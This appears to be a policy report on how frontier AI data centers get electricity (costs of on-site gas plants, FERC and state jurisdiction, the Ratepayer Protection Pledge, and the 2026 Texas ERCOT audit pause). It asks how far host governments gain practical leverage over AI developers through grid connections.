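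The example below compares the costs for a campus that peaks at 1,000 megawatts and averages 800. Its assumptions are round numbers rather than supplier quotes. Gas plants cost $2,000 per kilowatt, and the owner recovers 12 percent of that each year (roughly a 10 percent return over 20 years). Fuel and upkeep cost 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The utility charges $10 per kilowatt per month for backup, with an 85 percent minimum.

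| Arrangement | Plants built | Plants, per year | Fuel and upkeep | Utility minimum | Total | Per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grid connection, with 300 MW of spare plants | 1,300 MW | $312M | $280M | none | $592M | 8.5¢ |
| Grid backup for the whole campus | 1,000 MW | $240M | $280M | $102M | $622M | 8.9¢ |
| Grid backup for 300 MW | 1,000 MW | $240M | $280M | $31M | $551M | 7.9¢ |

Utility backup for the whole campus costs more than spare turbines, but backup for 300 megawatts costs less than half as much. A developer therefore has a good reason to keep a small grid connection if the utility will sell one. The utility's minimum charge then falls by 70 percent, which reduces how much the commission can require the campus to pay.

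All three totals are close to the 8.34 cents that Epoch AI assumes for grid power, but they assume a 20-year plant life, which favors on-site power. A company that wants turbines only until its grid connection arrives might have to recover their cost in five years. The separate campus would then pay about 13.6 cents, or about $370 million a year more than grid power would cost. On the figures used earlier for delays, though, a gigawatt of rented computing can earn about $3.5 billion a year after costs, so opening one month sooner would cover about nine months of the extra expense.

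The time saved depends on whether the developer can get turbines and a gas supply. SpaceXAI's turbines gave Colossus 2 a lead of three to ten months over Amazon's Indiana campus. A company that orders large turbines today faces a long queue. Co-location avoids that queue because the plant is already running, and it can avoid much of the wait for new wires. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a law firm's guide for developers, explains that a data center served mostly by the plant next door could reserve less grid service and potentially avoid expensive upgrades.

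Co-location adds no new supply, though. If a campus takes 500 megawatts from a nuclear plant that used to sell into PJM's market, other buyers have to replace that power, probably at a higher price.

### Which regulators remain

If a campus is fully separate from the grid, the state utility commission has no rate to set and no contract to approve. FERC also has little to regulate, since the campus uses no interstate lines. If the campus uses the grid for backup, the commission still regulates the utility's part of the supply. If the campus is co-located with a power plant, FERC still regulates the plant's connection to the transmission system, and state law determines whether the plant's owner may sell directly to the campus.

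Any campus that burns gas is still subject to air regulation. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a large new source of pollution needs a permit before construction starts. The threshold is 250 tons a year of a pollutant for most kinds of plant and 100 tons for some, and a gigawatt of gas plants will almost always exceed it. A state environmental agency usually issues the permit under federal standards, and it has a year to decide once the application is complete. That is much shorter than the wait for a new transmission line, but long enough that a company in a hurry may be tempted to start building without the permit.

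In the Southaven dispute, Mississippi's utility commission had no turbine contract to review, but the state's environmental regulator got SpaceXAI to agree to remove all the mobile turbines by July 2027. The turbines had already been running for well over a year when the company agreed.

The federal government can also issue emergency orders. In January 2026 an Energy Department order lasting less than five days let Duke Energy direct data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The department's *Order No. 202-26-43* shows that Duke asked for plants and backup generators to be allowed to run "notwithstanding permit and other limitations." Such orders can therefore override a state's air permit for a few days when the grid is short of power, but they don't help a company that wants to run turbines all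 year.

### State laws that open or close the path

A company that builds and owns a plant for its own use usually faces few obstacles from utility law. But many developers of frontier campuses would rather buy power from a specialist that builds the plant for them, and in much of the country that specialist would be selling inside a utility's exclusive territory. *State utility laws are the primary barrier*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that these monopoly laws are the main thing stopping technology companies from paying their own way. It says businesses are pushing for retail competition in ten monopoly states, including Wisconsin, Indiana, Louisiana and Michigan.

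Those four states also host four of the seven campuses described above, so monopoly laws have not kept the largest companies out. The institute's argument probably applies better to smaller developers, which can't persuade a utility to build three gas plants for them.

Utah opened this route in 2025 with Senate Bill 132, which lets very large customers turn to another supplier if the local utility can't serve them. That supplier's plants may have no connection to the utility's grid. Utah ranks sixth in announced data center capacity, behind five states with far more people. The law may have helped, but announced projects are weak evidence of that, and cheap land and gas pipelines could explain the ranking just as well.

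West Virginia's House Bill 2014, also from 2025, supports data centers served by their own local power systems and exempts them from county and city zoning and noise rules. A New Hampshire law passed the same year exempts suppliers from utility regulation if they stay off the grid. Texas, by contrast, reviews some campuses that attach to existing power plants.

These laws suggest that on-site power does not fully free a developer from state control. In each case the legislature decided how much of the utility commission's authority to give up, and it could restore some of it for future campuses. A developer that avoids one state's tariff this way still needs a state whose laws allow it.

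### Where federal authority stops

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and leaves retail service to the states. A data center is a retail customer but connects directly to the transmission system, and Congress did not have such customers in mind when it wrote the law.

The Supreme Court has let FERC regulate practices that directly affect wholesale prices, even when they also affect retail customers, as long as FERC doesn't set retail rates. A gigawatt campus affects wholesale prices wherever it connects, so how far FERC's authority over it extends is very much open to dispute.

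FERC regulates the study that finds an upgrade necessary and the rate that recovers its cost from the utilities using the network, but the state decides how each utility's customers split that cost. Suppose a $100 million upgrade is charged entirely to the utility that serves the campus, and the campus accounts for 10 percent of that utility's peak demand. Under the same FERC rules, the campus pays $10 million and other customers pay $90 million if the state commission divides the cost by share of peak, but the campus pays it all if the state has a tariff like Pennsylvania's model, which assigns such upgrades to the customer that caused them.

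FERC accepts this division. David Rosner, one of its commissioners, wrote in June that states have exclusive authority to decide how to split federally regulated transmission charges among their retail customers (Rosner 2026). He wrote that states also control permits for power plants and lines.

### The Energy Department's request and the PJM order

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked a rarely used power to make FERC consider a national rule on connecting large customers. His proposal covered customers of 20 megawatts or more, according to the law firm White & Case. FERC had never claimed authority over these connections.

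Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, set out the department's four legal grounds:

- connecting a large customer is part of providing transmission service, as connecting a power plant is
- these connections directly affect wholesale prices, which FERC regulates
- a federal rule would leave retail sales and siting to the states
- a large customer that asks to connect is asking for a service FERC already regulates

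The analogy to power plants is the best of these arguments, because FERC has set the terms for connecting plants since 2003 and its authority over them is well established. But a plant that connects to the transmission system sells wholesale, whereas a data center normally buys retail. The analogy therefore works for the wires and engineering studies, but much less well for the data center as a customer.

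FERC addressed co-location first, in a December 2025 order to PJM. It rejected the claim that the subject belongs to the states, finding that it has exclusive authority over how generators connect to interstate transmission (JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*). It left retail terms, plant siting and the mix of generation to the states, so developers still have to comply with each state's rules on who may sell power (Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*).

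The order required PJM to offer alternatives to its standard service, under which the grid must be ready to supply a customer's full demand at any time. Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers* describes them:

- **Firm contract demand:** the customer reserves a fixed number of megawatts, and PJM has no obligation to supply more.
- **Non-firm contract demand:** the customer pays for service as it uses it, and PJM supplies it only when the grid has room.
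- **Interim non-firm service:** a customer that wants full service can draw power when it is available until PJM's upgrades are finished.

The 1,000-megawatt campus in the table could reserve 300 megawatts under the firm version. If plants producing 500 megawatts then failed while the campus was at its peak, it would have 800 megawatts left and have to pause a fifth of its work. A company training a model may accept that more easily than one running a service for millions of users. Whatever the campus chooses, it still pays for some services that keep the whole grid stable.

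The order also found PJM's netting rules unjust because they let a customer subtract the output of its own plants before PJM calculated what it owed. A gigawatt campus with a gigawatt of turbines could have appeared to need almost nothing from the grid, though it would need a great deal if the turbines stopped. In June 2026 FERC confirmed that finding and set rates for the new services. It also decided that customers with their own generation should have an alternative to full service, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). A campus in PJM can therefore lower its grid charges with on-site plants only if it accepts a limit on how much power it can draw.

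In December, Rosner defended the order as common sense. He argued that regulators should allow a data center to connect directly to a power plant when doing so makes the grid cheaper for everyone.

### Six orders instead of one rule

On June 18, 2026, FERC issued "show cause" orders to the six grid operators it regulates, requiring each to show that its existing rules for large customers are fair or change them. FERC (2026), the order to PJM, describes "a host of urgent challenges" in serving these customers without harming reliability or raising costs. The orders apply to new customers of 50 megawatts or more on lines above 69 kilovolts, a higher threshold than the department had proposed.

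They cover five subjects, as the FERC announcement lists them:

1. **Applications and studies.** FERC wants clear procedures, which Wilson and Li say would include studies of 60 to 90 days and growing financial commitments from the customer. Operators would also have to consider equipment that gets more capacity out of existing lines.
2. **Cost shifts.** Operators would publish what each upgrade cost. Under a standard cost recovery agreement, the buyer of transmission service would commit to a minimum payment even if the campus never opened.
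3. **Co-location and on-site generation.** Rules would specify when a campus with its own plant needs transmission service and how the operator measures what it draws.
4. **Flexible customers.** Campuses willing to cut their use could take cheaper or earlier service.
5. **Plants built for nearby campuses.** Operators would study a new plant and a new campus together, which can reduce the upgrades that either would need alone.

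Wilson and Li describe how far each operator had got by then:

| Grid operator | Region | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPP | Great Plains | Furthest along, with special studies for large customers and the plants that serve them |
| PJM | Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest | Had filed co-location rules, but had none for other large customers |
| MISO | Upper Midwest to Louisiana | Fastest data center growth, at 43 percent a year since 2020, and no filing date |
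| NYISO | New York | Planned to file by December 2026, with co-location rules in 2027 |
| ISO-NE | New England | No specific rules and fewer proposed data centers |
| CAISO | California | Leaves customer connections to the transmission owners |

FERC cited these differences as its reason for avoiding a single rule. SPP had already solved several of the problems that MISO was only beginning to study, so a national rule would have made SPP start again. Wilson and Li add that FERC made its orders harder for states to challenge in court by ordering changes only from operators already under its authority. A national rule on connecting retail customers would have invited a lawsuit over the whole question.

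FERC's cautious approach stopped short of what the administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). Consumer advocates from five states also complained that the PJM order did not settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

The advocates' argument has merit because, in most states, the utility or another power supplier buys transmission service and the campus is its retail customer. A cost recovery agreement would commit the utility to pay for an upgrade even if the campus failed. Unless the state's tariff made the campus reimburse the utility, the utility's other customers would pay. The federal protection keeps the cost from spreading to other utilities, but households in the campus's own state still depend on their state commission to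 shield them from it.

### What happened in October

The operators had until August 17 to answer, though they could ask FERC to pause their cases. On October 9, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan for large customers, including an interim service and rules for customers to bring their own new capacity. It found that PJM's plan to cut power to customers who lacked matching new generation intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory, as Howland reports.

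The rejection is the clearest recent sign that FERC takes the limit on its authority over retail service seriously. PJM's last capacity auction left it short of reserves, and a rule requiring large customers to bring supply or face cuts would have helped. But deciding which retail customers go without power comes close to deciding the terms of their service, which is a state matter. A state commission can still impose such a condition, but only on campuses in its own state.

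On the same day, FERC approved large-load transmission rules from Duke Energy Carolinas. Duke does not belong to a regional grid operator, so the June orders didn't apply to it, though FERC had encouraged such utilities to file their own proposals. The rules aim to protect Duke's customers from the cost of connecting large customers, according to *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns* (Howland, 2026). Rosner called them "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections." He also said that consumer protections were "inadequate across the country" and that FERC might need to do more.

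On November 16, PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals, as Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. If these are ordinary rate filings, FERC has 60 days to act on them, so its decisions are due by mid-January. The National Law Review suggests that the PJM co-location case may show how FERC will treat the other five operators.

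### The argument over a national rule

Supporters of a federal standard argue that a campus affects other states because it can raise capacity prices across a whole region. Rosner also notes that current rules encourage developers to "shop around" among utilities, which wastes engineers' time and distorts forecasts. Uniform requirements for fees, land and deposits across a region would discourage this better than separate state rules.

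NARUC, which represents the state commissions, asked FERC to state in any final rule that it was not claiming authority over the equipment that connects customers or over sales to them. It also wanted FERC not to undo state decisions about who may supply retail customers and how to assign generation costs. In a state where one utility owns the plants, for example, a campus that could go to FERC for transmission and buy its power elsewhere could avoid the state's minimum bill, even if the utility had already started work on a plant to serve it.

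The two sides disagree less than the rhetoric suggests. RTO Insider's *Rosner Voices Support for Large Load ANOPR* reports that Rosner backed the department's claim of federal authority and stressed cooperation with the states. Commissioner Lindsay See called the task "joint and overlapping" for FERC, other federal agencies, the states and the utilities (See 2026). Regional spillovers are a good argument for federal rules on studies, upgrade costs and capacity markets, but a poor one for federal control over the contract between a utility and a campus, because most of the risk in that contract falls on customers in the same state.

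A national rule remains possible. FERC kept the Energy Department's request open, and Commissioner David LaCerte said, as "a statement of duty" rather than a threat, that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to fix their rules (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

### A national promise without a penalty

The White House has also sought uniform terms through a voluntary pledge. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI accepted the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on March 4, 2026. *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reports that 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, signed in July. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page, more than 300 organizations have now signed, including TVA. Together they deliver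 roughly 80 percent of the power that American homes and businesses use.

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five commitments. Companies will pay the full cost of new power supply for their data centers, pay for the grid upgrades they need, negotiate separate rates that they pay whether or not they use the power, invest in local jobs, and offer their backup generators to the grid when power is scarce.

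If campuses in PJM met the commitment to new supply by adding as much generation as they used, they would stop raising the capacity price for everyone else, which no state tariff can do. But the pledge sets no date for the new plants, so a campus that opened in 2027 with a plant promised for 2031 would push prices up for four years.

The promise to pay for unused power resembles a minimum-take clause, but it sets no minimum share, contract length, collateral or exit fee. Meta could keep this promise for all 15 years of its Louisiana contract and then leave with half the cost of the gas plants still unpaid.

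The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) calls the pledge national policy but names no penalty for breaking it. CEPR's *Expose the Heist*, from a left-leaning research group, calls it "a pinky swear." The White House answers that the state regulators, utilities and electricity buyers who set power prices have all now joined, which is not quite true of the regulators. The governors who signed promised to apply the pledge only "to the greatest extent possible" in their positions, and in most states an independent commission sets the rates. Mississippi's governor signed, but the state has taken away its commission's authority to review contracts between utilities and data centers, so nobody there is well placed to check whether a contract keeps the promise.

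Anthropic isn't on the White House's list of signatories, and neither is TeraWulf, which is building the Hawesville campus that Anthropic will lease. The campus's power supplier, Big Rivers, did sign. The governors of Virginia and Pennsylvania, the states ranked second and fifth in projected data center capacity, did not sign.

Such promises work when tariffs make them enforceable. The chief executive of PPL, a utility that signed the pledge, pointed to its "regulator-approved, enforceable tariffs" in the White House's *What They Are Saying* (2026). Where a commission has written the pledge's ideas into a tariff, a customer that doesn't pay is breaking a contract. Congress could do the same nationally, and it began moving bills on the subject in the week of the July signing, according to Patel's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (2026).

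The pledge has already had an effect through a state commission. In September, North Carolina's regulators refused Duke's request to build a gas turbine plant, citing its "staggering" cost and uncertain need. In their order, they noted that Duke had signed the pledge and said the utility had not shown to what extent the plant was meant to serve data centers (DiGangi, 2026, *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over ‘staggering’ cost*). The commission could have refused the plant without the pledge. But a utility that has promised to make data centers pay for their own plants now has a harder time asking for a plant without naming the customers it will serve.

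### How much of their hold states keep

On-site power reduces a utility commission's influence far more than it reduces the state's. A developer that dislikes Ohio's tariff could build its own power plants in Ohio instead of moving to Texas, so strict terms may change how a campus gets its power more often than where it is built. The commission can no longer impose a minimum bill or collateral on the campus, but it also has fewer wires and plants whose costs could fall on other customers. Households lose the contribution that a steady customer would have made to the grid's fixed costs. The state's environmental agency, siting rules and legislature matter more, and developers can compare states on those as easily as on electric rates.

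On-site power is also a more limited way around state terms than the number of announced projects suggests. Among the seven campuses, only those around Memphis took most of their early power from on-site turbines, and SpaceXAI is now asking TVA for more power. Few companies want to run a gigawatt of gas plants for 20 years if a utility will eventually supply the power instead. Many campuses will probably start on their own power and join the grid later, when they would come under state terms and be too expensive to move.

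Federal rules apply to more of the large campuses but change less about each one. Five of the seven are in regions covered by the June orders: New Carlisle and New Albany in PJM, and Mount Pleasant, Richland Parish and Saline Township in MISO. Memphis and Abilene are outside them. In the covered regions, a 90-day study could replace one that now takes 6 to 18 months. The line extension that follows would still take 18 to 60 months and need state permits.

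If speed decides where campuses go, uniform studies would remove only a small part of the difference between states. Most of that difference comes from how quickly each state lets companies build lines and plants. An interim service open to all large customers would do more, because a campus could open years before its upgrades were finished. FERC has approved that service for campuses beside power plants in PJM. Its decision on PJM's November proposal may show whether other campuses can have it.

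## The case that host governments gain authority over frontier AI

Campuses that generate their own electricity still depend on the state they are in, and campuses on the grid depend on it much more. Some AI policy researchers conclude that host governments, whatever their formal powers, will gain practical authority over frontier AI, meaning the ability to find out about it, delay it, put conditions on it or stop it.

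A frontier AI campus is too large to hide or to move easily, and its chips can't run without power. An official who controls the grid connection therefore hears about a project years before it opens, and can delay it, ask for something in return, or cut its power later. The best evidence of what a host government can do comes from Texas, where the governor used this leverage in August 2026 to stop large data centers from joining the state's main grid.

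### From chips to places

The argument grew out of research on "compute governance", the use of computing hardware as a means of regulating AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave four reasons why governments can regulate hardware more easily than data or algorithms:

- Officials can detect it, because frontier training takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a great deal of power.
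- Suppliers can withhold it, because a chip is a physical object and not a file that anyone can copy.
- Officials can count it, since chips have known speeds and come in whole numbers.
- Very few companies can design and make the most advanced chips.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues thought governments could use these properties to see what developers were doing, steer computing power toward some uses and enforce rules. They also warned that developers keep learning to do more with less computing power, which weakens any control based on it.

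A campus is at least as easy to detect, withhold and measure as a chip. Satellite images show it, a utility can refuse to connect it, and its megawatts indicate roughly how many chips it holds. But no state controls electricity the way a few companies and governments control advanced chips. OpenAI uses or plans campuses in Texas, Michigan and Wisconsin, so a refusal in one of those states would slow the company but not stop it.

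Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins applied the idea to countries in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). They mapped which countries host the AI chips that cloud companies rent out, and separated those with chips suited to training from those whose chips are better suited to running finished models. They argued that hosting such chips leaves a country better placed to impose rules on AI. But a country's legislature can make laws on almost anything, while the agency that controls the power connection in an American state is usually a utility commission or grid operator with a much narrower job.

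Immobility might help a host through what the economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) as the "obsolescing bargain." A foreign company planning a mine or oil field gets generous terms because it can still go elsewhere. Once it has spent the money, the government can ask for more. TVA did this on a small scale in August 2026, when it raised rates by about 10 percent for data centers it already served. Long special contracts probably limit such changes, so a 15-year contract like Meta's in Louisiana may protect the company as well as other customers.

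### Texas before the pause

Senate Bill 6, the 2025 Texas law that makes developers prove they control their land, applies to customers of 75 megawatts or more. It directed regulators to write financial and disclosure standards for those customers, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). The law also gives the state a way to cut their power, by requiring large customers that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when the grid runs so short that blackouts begin. Before that point, ERCOT can order customers with enough backup generation to switch to it.

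To connect to an existing power plant, a campus needs an ERCOT study and, in most cases, approval from the Public Utility Commission of Texas. According to Compute Law Blog, an unsigned legal site, the first approval came in April 2026, for a campus beside a wind farm that belongs to the developer Crusoe.

By this summer developers had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts to the ERCOT grid, more than five times its record peak demand, and about 90 percent of that was for data centers. ERCOT used to study each project separately but is now studying the first group together, in a process called Batch Zero. ERCOT (2026) found that about 205 gigawatts were eligible for Batch Zero as of July 28. It left out 315 projects that had no qualifying study and 47 whose developers had not submitted an electrical model by the July deadline.

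Developers badly want a place in Batch Zero. Webb (2026) reports in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* that projects in the batch could get most of the power available on the grid between now and 2032, while later projects may wait years for new lines. Officials consider about 65 gigawatts of the batch the most likely to open in that period.

On June 10 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the infrastructure that serves them, including transmission lines, substations and grid upgrades, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The order resembles the strictest part of Pennsylvania's model tariff, but Abbott issued it by letter, while Pennsylvania's commission took months of comments from utilities, companies and consumer advocates. Abbott also told the Texas utility commission and ERCOT to report by July 17 on what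 they had done, where their statutes limited them and which new laws they wanted. DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026), a law firm's summary, says their response would make data centers contribute toward lower household bills, screen projects more carefully and stop large data centers from diverting existing power away from the grid.

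### The August pause

Abbott wrote again on August 3, telling the two bodies to audit every data center in the connection process before letting any more go ahead. ERCOT halted the Batch Zero study the same day. It also stopped approving the start of service for data centers and cryptocurrency sites of 75 megawatts or more, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). Factories of the same size could still connect, and so could smaller data centers.

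Developers could continue construction under Governor Abbott's order, although the title of DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* makes it sound like a ban on building. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) stresses that the order was not a moratorium on development. According to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, the pause may not apply in about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid, or to campuses that use only their own power plants.

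Abbott had called Texas the "epicenter" of AI development a year earlier, when he was courting large projects. By August he was running for reelection, and a Fox News poll had him one point ahead of his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium until the legislature met. Texas voters complained about water, land, noise, power lines and bills. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* cites a June poll in which 56 percent of respondents opposed data centers in their communities.

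ERCOT divided the audit into two parts:

| | Eligibility verification | Community impact review |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Projects of 75 MW or more in Batch Zero that have not started service | Data centers and cryptocurrency sites of 25 MW or more that have not started service |
| What ERCOT checks | Land, permits, construction contracts, equipment orders, deposits and the customer who will use the power | Effects on local communities, including water use |
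| Evidence | Documents, and visits to some sites | Written answers, with a consultant's help in checking some of them |
| If a developer doesn't respond | ERCOT removes the project from Batch Zero | ERCOT identifies it in a confidential version of the report |

ERCOT had already planned the eligibility checks as part of Batch Zero. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler 2026) quotes ERCOT's general counsel, Chad Seely, saying that the governor's letter moved them "to the front of the line". Abbott could speed up the checks because ERCOT's rules already let it disqualify a project that failed them. The community questions were mostly new, and ERCOT has announced a much weaker penalty for those. But Abbott wrote that any project failing the audit "must be denied", so the commission may go further.

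Abbott also asked who owns and controls each project. Officials could learn from the answers which larger company is behind an application. But only ERCOT's staff would necessarily see the answers, and they had no stated plan to use them except to judge whether a project was genuine.

The audit may show how much more likely developers are to comply with a legal duty when their power connection depends on it. The Texas Water Development Board had already sent data centers a mandatory survey on water use, and only 17 percent answered, although ignoring it can be a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $500. Fewer than 30 percent answered the utility commission's voluntary survey. If nearly all the developers in Batch Zero answer ERCOT, the threat of losing power will have been more effective than the fine. But the water survey went to data centers that already had electricity. A host seems to have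 the most leverage just before a campus opens and much less afterward, contrary to what the obsolescing bargain predicts.

### The September rules

The commission was also writing the permanent connection standards that Senate Bill 6 called for. Under a draft, a developer that withdrew a project would have recovered only 20 percent of the deposit left after paying the utility's costs. The deposit is $50,000 per megawatt, so a developer that dropped a gigawatt campus would have got back at most $10 million of its $50 million.

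On September 18, during the audit, the commission adopted a milder version of the interconnection rules. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission eliminated a non-refundable fee and gave developers longer to meet their deadlines for starting service. The governor's appointees on the commission thus made it cheaper to apply while he was holding projects back.

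One explanation is that the two measures serve the same aim, since a developer that can get its money back is more likely to withdraw a weak project. The state also gains from data centers and may not want to deter serious projects. Texas has worked hard to attract them, and is expected to forgo $3.3 billion in sales tax from data centers in its 2028–2029 budget, up from $14.6 million in 2014–2015.

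### What the pause did to projects

ERCOT's pause held up 17 projects that had finished every step except the last approval. They were expected to start service by the end of 2026 and would eventually draw 6,608 megawatts together, an average of about 390 each, so some of them are probably frontier campuses. ERCOT expected six more, with 1,959 megawatts, to be ready in the first quarter of 2027. It got the commission's permission to keep such projects in its stability studies, because a project that missed a study would have been delayed again after the audit ended.

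ERCOT conditionally sorted the remaining projects in early September (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026). On September 18 it published its questions about community impacts (Weber, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*, 2026).

As of December 5, the audit is almost over. ERCOT plans to file both reports on December 10, and the commission meets on December 17. Octus, a financial data company, wrote in August that every project in the pipeline would stay on hold until then. ERCOT has also said it will miss the April 9, 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero study. An analyst quoted in Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026) thought the legislative session starting in January might cause further delay.

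At Occam Edge's estimate of $150 million a month per gigawatt, the landlord of a finished gigawatt campus would lose about $670 million in rent over the roughly four and a half months from August 3 to December 17. Most of the 17 projects would lose far less, since they planned to reach full size over about five years. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expected the audit to delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion. That is about $300 million per gigawatt, or two months of rent.

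No developer is known to have moved a project out of Texas because of the pause. A lawyer told Webb that one client had asked whether it was too late to get its deposit back. He said small developers can't easily afford to keep their financing in place while they wait. An investor thought the larger companies could wait out the delay. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that within a week of the governor's letter, a growing group of operators, including Skybox Datacenters and Mara, had promised to meet his standards.

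Probably few developers have left Texas. A developer that gave up a place in Batch Zero would lose its claim on the power available until 2032 and might wait two to six years for a line somewhere else. Four months of uncertainty is minor by comparison. Texas's experience therefore fits the view that speed and available power decide where campuses go, and suggests that a state with power to offer can impose a costly delay without losing projects. It offers little evidence about the effects of a longer pause. If ERCOT's study slips into 2028, developers with sites in other states will have a stronger reason to build there first.

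An easier way for developers to avoid the pause was to build in a part of Texas that ERCOT doesn't cover. Meta was building a data center in one such area, El Paso, during the pause, but it had chosen the site earlier, so this doesn't show that Meta was avoiding the audit. Future requests to El Paso Electric and to utilities in the Panhandle would show whether other developers are avoiding it.

### Six ways a host can act

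Texas used several powers at once, and other hosts have used similar ones separately. The table gives one real use of each.

| Power | Use | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | ERCOT left 362 projects out of Batch Zero in July 2026 | The developers can apply to a later batch |
| Delay | New York stopped approving new data centers in July 2026 for up to a year | The halt ends when the state has written its rules |
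| Price | Virginia's commission approved GS-5, which would cost a gigawatt campus about $110 million more a year than the older rate | That is about 1 percent of what the campus costs to own and run |
| Condition | Michigan's commission attached conditions when it approved the Saline Township contracts | The conditions protect other electricity customers |
| Disclose | Abbott ordered developers to reveal who owns and controls their projects | Officials learn about the site, not what runs on it |
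| Curtail | xAI had to be ready to cut its demand in Memphis when the grid was strained | The trigger is a shortage of power |

Delay is the most powerful of these against a rich company, because a lost month can cost more than a year of higher rates. It is also the easiest to use, since an official who hasn't finished a review doesn't have to justify a final decision. Refusal leaves the developer free to try another county or state.

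Many governments have now chosen to delay new data centers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, according to *Texas governor pauses new data center development pending audits* (Arevalo, 2026). In September the board of Loudoun County, the center of Northern Virginia's data center industry, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD. Developers can avoid a local pause more easily than a statewide halt because they can usually find another county on the same transmission line. Local pauses might matter more if whole regions adopted them.

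Voters can also choose who uses these powers. Georgia elects its utility commissioners, and in November 2025 its voters replaced two Republican incumbents with Democrats who had campaigned against rising electricity bills. Officials elected over bills have a strong incentive to demand higher minimum charges from data centers, but little to ask which AI models are trained there.

### From megawatts to models

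No utility commission or host state has publicly used a decision about electricity service to require anything about AI safety, model testing or what a company trains. Special contracts are partly secret, so one could contain such a requirement, but a utility has no obvious reason to want it. The Ohio, Virginia and Pennsylvania rules cover money, equipment and time. Texas came closest, because Abbott singled out data centers by what they do and had ERCOT hold them back while factories connected, but his questions covered only public money, electricity, water, effects on neighbors and ownership.

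ERCOT requires each developer to submit a simulation of how its campus will behave electrically, such as how fast its demand might drop after a fault. By August it had reviewed 290 of these and found about 18 percent acceptable on the first try. ERCOT can insist on changes because its engineers know what a good simulation looks like. They have no comparable way to judge whether an AI developer has tested an AI model for dangerous abilities.

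A state could avoid that problem by asking for a certificate from an outside auditor. ERCOT already accepts signed legal declarations for many of its requirements, so it would need to check only the certificate, not the model. Three other difficulties would remain.

The company applying for power is often not the one training the model. At Abilene, Lancium arranged the grid connection for a site that OpenAI uses. ERCOT asks applicants to confirm who will take the electricity, but that customer may be a landlord or a cloud company. Neither controls what the AI developer trains, although a landlord could write the state's requirement into the lease.

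Approval also comes too early, because a commission may approve a campus two or more years before it opens, and the tenant may train several generations of models there. An effective requirement would have to last as long as the campus had power, with regular reports and a penalty for violations. Large-load tariffs are a precedent, since they create duties lasting 12 years or more. But tariff penalties are usually financial, and the most severe is disconnection, which a commission would hesitate to use over a late safety report.

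Senate Bill 6 lets ERCOT cut a large customer's supply when the grid runs short of power, but not because a model is behaving dangerously. In such an emergency, a governor might claim emergency powers to order the cutoff anyway and let the courts decide later whether that was legal. Even then, a campus with its own turbines could keep running, and the company could already have copied the model to a data center in another state.

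There is still a good case that hosts have more practical authority than their rules give them. Skybox and Mara promised to meet Abbott's standards before the state had settled what they were, and the Data Center Coalition publicly welcomed an audit that its members had not asked for. They acted to avoid costly delays rather than to meet a legal duty. A frontier developer would probably much rather report on its safety testing than wait another month, so a governor who asked for a report might well get it. The argument is weaker because no governor has tried this. A company might agree to describe its water use but refuse to reveal anything about a model, for fear of setting a precedent for 49 other states.

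### What a commission may lawfully require

A utility commission that tried to regulate AI through a power connection would be limited by the statute that created it. Legislatures give these commissions particular powers, usually to set fair rates and ensure reliable service. Many of the statutes also mention the "public interest", which can seem to let a commission consider almost anything.

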